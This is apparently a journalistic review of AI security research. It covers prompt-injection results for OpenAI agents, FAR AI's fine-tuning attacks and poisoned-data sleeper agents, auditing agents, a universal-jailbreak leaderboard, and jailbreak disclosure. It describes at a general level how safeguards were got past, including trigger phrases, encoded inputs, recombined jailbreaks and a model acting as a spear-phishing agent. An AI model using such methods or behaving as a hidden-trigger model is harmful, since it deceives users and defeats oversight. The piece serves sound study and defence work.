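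OpenAI's internal results look even better, with Astra resisting 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. But those attacks came from GPT-Red, the automated attacker OpenAI had also used to train Astra to resist such attacks, so the outside test is more informative.

Tests by human attackers may also make a model look safer than it is. In an earlier comparison by OpenAI, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%.

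Results are worse across a wider range of models. In *INFUSE* (2026), an academic benchmark that includes older and smaller models, attacks compromised the agent in an average of 19.6% of runs. Planted instructions also interfered with users' tasks, lowering GPT-4o-mini's task score from 77.5% to 62.6%.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

OpenAI no longer presents prompt injection as a flaw it expects to eliminate. In a December 2025 post quoted by VentureBeat, it said the problem, much like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aimed instead to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly.

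According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective prompt injection attacks now resemble the manipulation of a person more than a blunt command. In 2025, outside researchers reported one that posed as a routine work email and succeeded in half of the tests with a particular user request. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss such messages because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

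The company therefore recommends designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. It compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps the refunds they can issue, because some customers will lie. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, likewise lists how developers authorize tools among the choices that can contain or amplify these weaknesses.

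An attacker needs a way to influence the model and an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, and OpenAI's security engineers look for both. In the 2023 transfer experiment, the uploaded file supplied the influence and the payment function supplied the action. ChatGPT now checks for a similar combination. If the model is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, the software either blocks it or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. A similar check on the transfer function would have shown the payment to a user who had asked only for a summary.

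## OpenAI's response and what has changed since

OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly on the FAR AI study, and there seems to be no public account of what it did about the findings. By the time the paper came out, OpenAI's fine-tuning filter blocked the dataset that Zhan and colleagues had used, so the company had apparently tightened it. The filter still did not block the FAR AI team's own attacks.

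In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave said that when he finds a flaw in a leading company's model, he tells the developer first and then allows between four weeks and three months, depending on how long a fix should take. This is his general practice, so it doesn't establish what FAR AI told OpenAI in this case, or when.

Security researchers have long given software companies time to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a company can often write a patch within weeks. Gleave thought this practice suited AI models less well. Some flaws require retraining the model and others require research that might take years, so the waiting period can end before the flaw is fixed. For fine-tuning, his example, he expected no good solution in the near term and thought the best a company could do was to "really lock down access" to the feature.

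He favoured publishing anyway. He said the team's attacks were fairly obvious, so a capable adversary such as a government would learn little from them, although less skilled people might pick up ideas. He thought publishing would inform policymakers and let far more researchers work on the problem than the companies employ. He was also wary of only the companies knowing about such failures, because they have a strong incentive to play them down.

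Nathan Labenz, the programme's host, had been more reluctant to publish. While testing GPT-4 before its release, he found that it would act as a spear-phishing agent, chatting with a chosen target to deceive them, even though his instructions did not hide the purpose. He reported this to OpenAI, but the same instructions kept working in later releases. He published his account about a year later, once the newest version had begun to refuse. It is one person's account of one flaw.

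### From checking the data to checking the model

In 2023, OpenAI described only a screen on customers' training files. During 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, also began to advertise tests of the fine-tuned models. In May, Microsoft opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public with automated evaluations of harmful outputs, as its employee AliciaFrame (2024) announced. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o fine-tuning three months later, it said that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. There is no evidence that the FAR AI study prompted either change. Three research groups had published attacks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service by the end of 2023, and any or none of them could have influenced these changes.

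OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes the test in more detail. When a training job finishes, OpenAI assesses the new model's behaviour in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, sensitive data and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers fall short of the pass mark for any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the developer which category it failed. The guide does not give the pass marks or the questions, and OpenAI advises developers to run their own tests too.

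A check like this should catch some of what FAR AI did in 2023. The GPT-4 that the team trained on 100 "benign" question-and-answer pairs complied with more than a third of harmful requests when asked plainly, which a decent test should detect. The model trained on book passages and then on everyday instructions would be harder to catch, and might pass unless OpenAI also tries requests that come with the opening of an answer. The attacks on narrower subjects look even harder to catch. The propaganda category covers praise or assistance for ideologies that break OpenAI's rules, which doesn't obviously include a slanted view of Hillary Clinton, and no category mentions malicious links in sample code.

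Monitoring a model while people use it can fill some of these gaps, since a narrow bias shows up once users ask about the subject. But Gleave pointed out in the interview that this only helps where a company can tolerate some misuse before it acts. Closing an account does little good once the user has obtained plans for a weapon.

Stricter checks also affect honest customers. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer complained that a version of GPT-4.1 mini trained to plan data analyses had failed the safety tests, and that a dataset that had previously passed now failed with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this happening again.

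### How well the newer checks worked

FAR AI returned to OpenAI's fine-tuning service in October 2024. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) examined how much harm a small amount of bad data could do. The researchers built three datasets of 5,000 examples each, all harmless except for up to 2% that were poisoned. The poisoned examples in the first dataset were answers to harmful questions, and those in the second were politically skewed news about Joe Biden. Those in the third trained a model to write safe code for 2024 and vulnerable code for 2025. Researchers call a model with this kind of hidden behaviour a sleeper agent.

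OpenAI's checks caught this ordinary poisoned data on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, except that GPT-4o mini learned the sleeper behaviour when 2% of the training data was poisoned. The older GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo still picked up moderate amounts of harmful behaviour. Customers could still fine-tune those models, and an attacker would presumably choose whichever model was easiest. A newer method from the same team got past all the defences, including GPT-4o's.

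The study is also relevant to Gleave's suspicion that larger models are easier to corrupt. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 23 open models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on the same kinds of data. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, and the team could only guess why.

A year later, in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried using an AI agent to inspect fine-tuning jobs. They ran eight published attacks and five harmless jobs through OpenAI's service, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All eight attacks got past the existing checks. In several of them, no single training example looked harmful, and some of the resulting models behaved well until someone used a particular trigger phrase or wrote in a code the model had learned in training.

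Their auditor was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with tools to read the training file, question both the original and fine-tuned models, run a standard set of 330 harmful requests, and write programs to disguise those requests based on what it found in the training data. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The company running the service would choose the score at which to block a model.

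The auditor caught the attacks in 56.2% of audits when it had every tool available and the threshold was set to raise a false alarm in 1% of audits of harmless jobs. Reading the training data alone gave 23.1%, and running the standard requests alone gave 19.4%. Combining the tools helps because the auditor can learn from the data how an attacker would talk to the model, then do the same.

That is a real improvement on checks that all eight attacks had passed, but the 1% false-alarm rate is based on a single false alarm in 100 audits, 20 on each of the five harmless models. When the threshold allowed no false alarms, detection fell to 6.2% with the full set of tools, although it was 45.3% with a smaller set. Even a true rate of 1% could be a burden for a large service. If one job in every 1,000 were malicious, then among 100,000 jobs the auditor would catch about 56 of the 100 attacks and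 wrongly flag 999 harmless jobs, or about 18 for each attack caught.

Some of those alarms might be useful warnings for an honest developer, though, like Bob in FAR AI's stories. Egler and colleagues attribute part of the auditor's error to harmless jobs that really had weakened a model by accident.

### What remains of the two products

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retirements. On 2 July, OpenAI shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027.

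By mid-2026, OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning listed only the three GPT-4.1 models, and the smallest was scheduled to shut down in October. The other two, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, were due to shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions along with their base models, so a customer who trained GPT-4.1 on the last possible day would have about a week to use the result. GPT-4 and its fine-tuned versions, which FAR AI tested, were due to shut down on 23 October 2026.

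The closure comes close to what Gleave recommended in 2024, but OpenAI gave no security reason in its notices, so it shouldn't be counted as a response to him. It also may not end fine-tuning of the same models elsewhere. In February 2026, before OpenAI announced the wind-down, Microsoft extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers, according to davevoutila's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026).

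OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice, according to its *Assistants migration guide*. Its stated reason was that it had moved the features into the Responses API, a newer interface that it considered easier to use. The Responses API also offers web search and computer control, so a model that someone misdirects today can have more ways to act than the assistants FAR AI attacked. But the developer's own code now manages the loop in which the model requests function calls and receives the results, so a careful developer has an obvious place to check each request.

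OpenAI has also changed how it polices use. Under the rules in its *Safety checks*, it sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email. If it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access. Developers can also attach an anonymous identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the whole application.

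Those identifiers address misuse by an honest developer's customers, which account bans could not solve in 2023. But they are optional, and a blocked user can return under a new account unless the developer prevents it. OpenAI says the blocks are aimed mainly at suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so they would probably do little to prevent a fraudulent refund or a slanted summary. For those attacks, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* leaves much of the work to developers. It advises them to attack their own applications, including with prompt injections, and to have a person review outputs wherever possible.

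### FAR AI's later role

In 2023 the FAR AI team used ordinary customer accounts to attack models that were already on sale. FAR AI now tests models for OpenAI and other developers before release, and tests released models for government bodies, including the EU's AI Office.

FAR AI also began to compare companies publicly. The first edition of its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four companies' flagship models for universal jailbreaks in June and July 2026. These are reusable ways of wording a request that get a model to help with at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The five fields were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each.

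The team broke known jailbreaks into 67 components, many of them from public forums and code repositories, and recombined them. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. The team first tried every attack on a small sample of requests, then ran only the attacks that did well on the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
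|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost. The figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound from FAR AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The team credits those models' results to more than a year of work on layered defences, such as separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs. This is an encouraging sign of what money and persistence can achieve. Because the methods are public, the other two models' results are rather damning.

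Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to a model's answers. These attacks cost more but work best against well-defended models. GPT-5.6 Sol had a clean result in the test, but by early August Gleave himself was citing a universal jailbreak that had got the model to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI is also one of FAR AI's testing partners, which is relevant when judging its model's place in the top group.

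The leaderboard covers only the plain text interface. The team sent each attack as a message through the API, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and scored the text that came back. It did not give the models agent software or test fine-tuning. A model can therefore rank first while its developer's other interfaces remain open to attack, a gap that Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, who worked on both projects, pointed out in 2023. The choice is understandable because a single simple interface makes four companies' models easy to compare, but buyers and regulators may well mistake the ranking for an assessment of the whole product.

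### Reporting a flaw

Before publishing the leaderboard, FAR AI sent the companies an unredacted report, which it could do because it knew whom to contact. Most researchers don't, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper, who finds jailbreaks and works at the research nonprofit MATS, ran into this problem in October 2025, when he emailed the maker of Grok about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

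Part of the essay's complaint is that researchers lack channels for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and Grok's maker, SpaceXAI, either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. These agreements can last indefinitely, even after the flaw is fixed, and may stop researchers from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish.

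OpenAI invites developers to send "any safety or security issues" to its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that standard security channels often exclude jailbreaks, it is doubtful that the program helps someone who has found one. The researcher may also have broken OpenAI's usage rules just by looking for it.

They want companies to accept reports all year round, publish their grading criteria, and share jailbreak data with one another. They also want companies to require secrecy only for harmful outputs and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. In the longer run they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive and grade reports, alert every affected company and the relevant governments at once, and later help researchers publish. It would be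 modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though it depends on companies choosing to take part.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave both look for jailbreaks and would benefit from such a system, but there is some evidence that companies can accept one. Anthropic recently opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that it set up the channel because the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber abilities.

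The essay reports an objection from only one company, Google, which doesn't think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave himself took a position similar to Google's in 2024, when he said that many flaws in AI models had no quick patch. Defences have changed since then. A company can now update a filter outside the model without retraining the model, so a report about a jailbreak may lead to a fix within the few months that a researcher is willing to wait. But fine-tuning changes the model itself, and a company that learns of a fine-tuning attack could still have no quick remedy except to restrict access.
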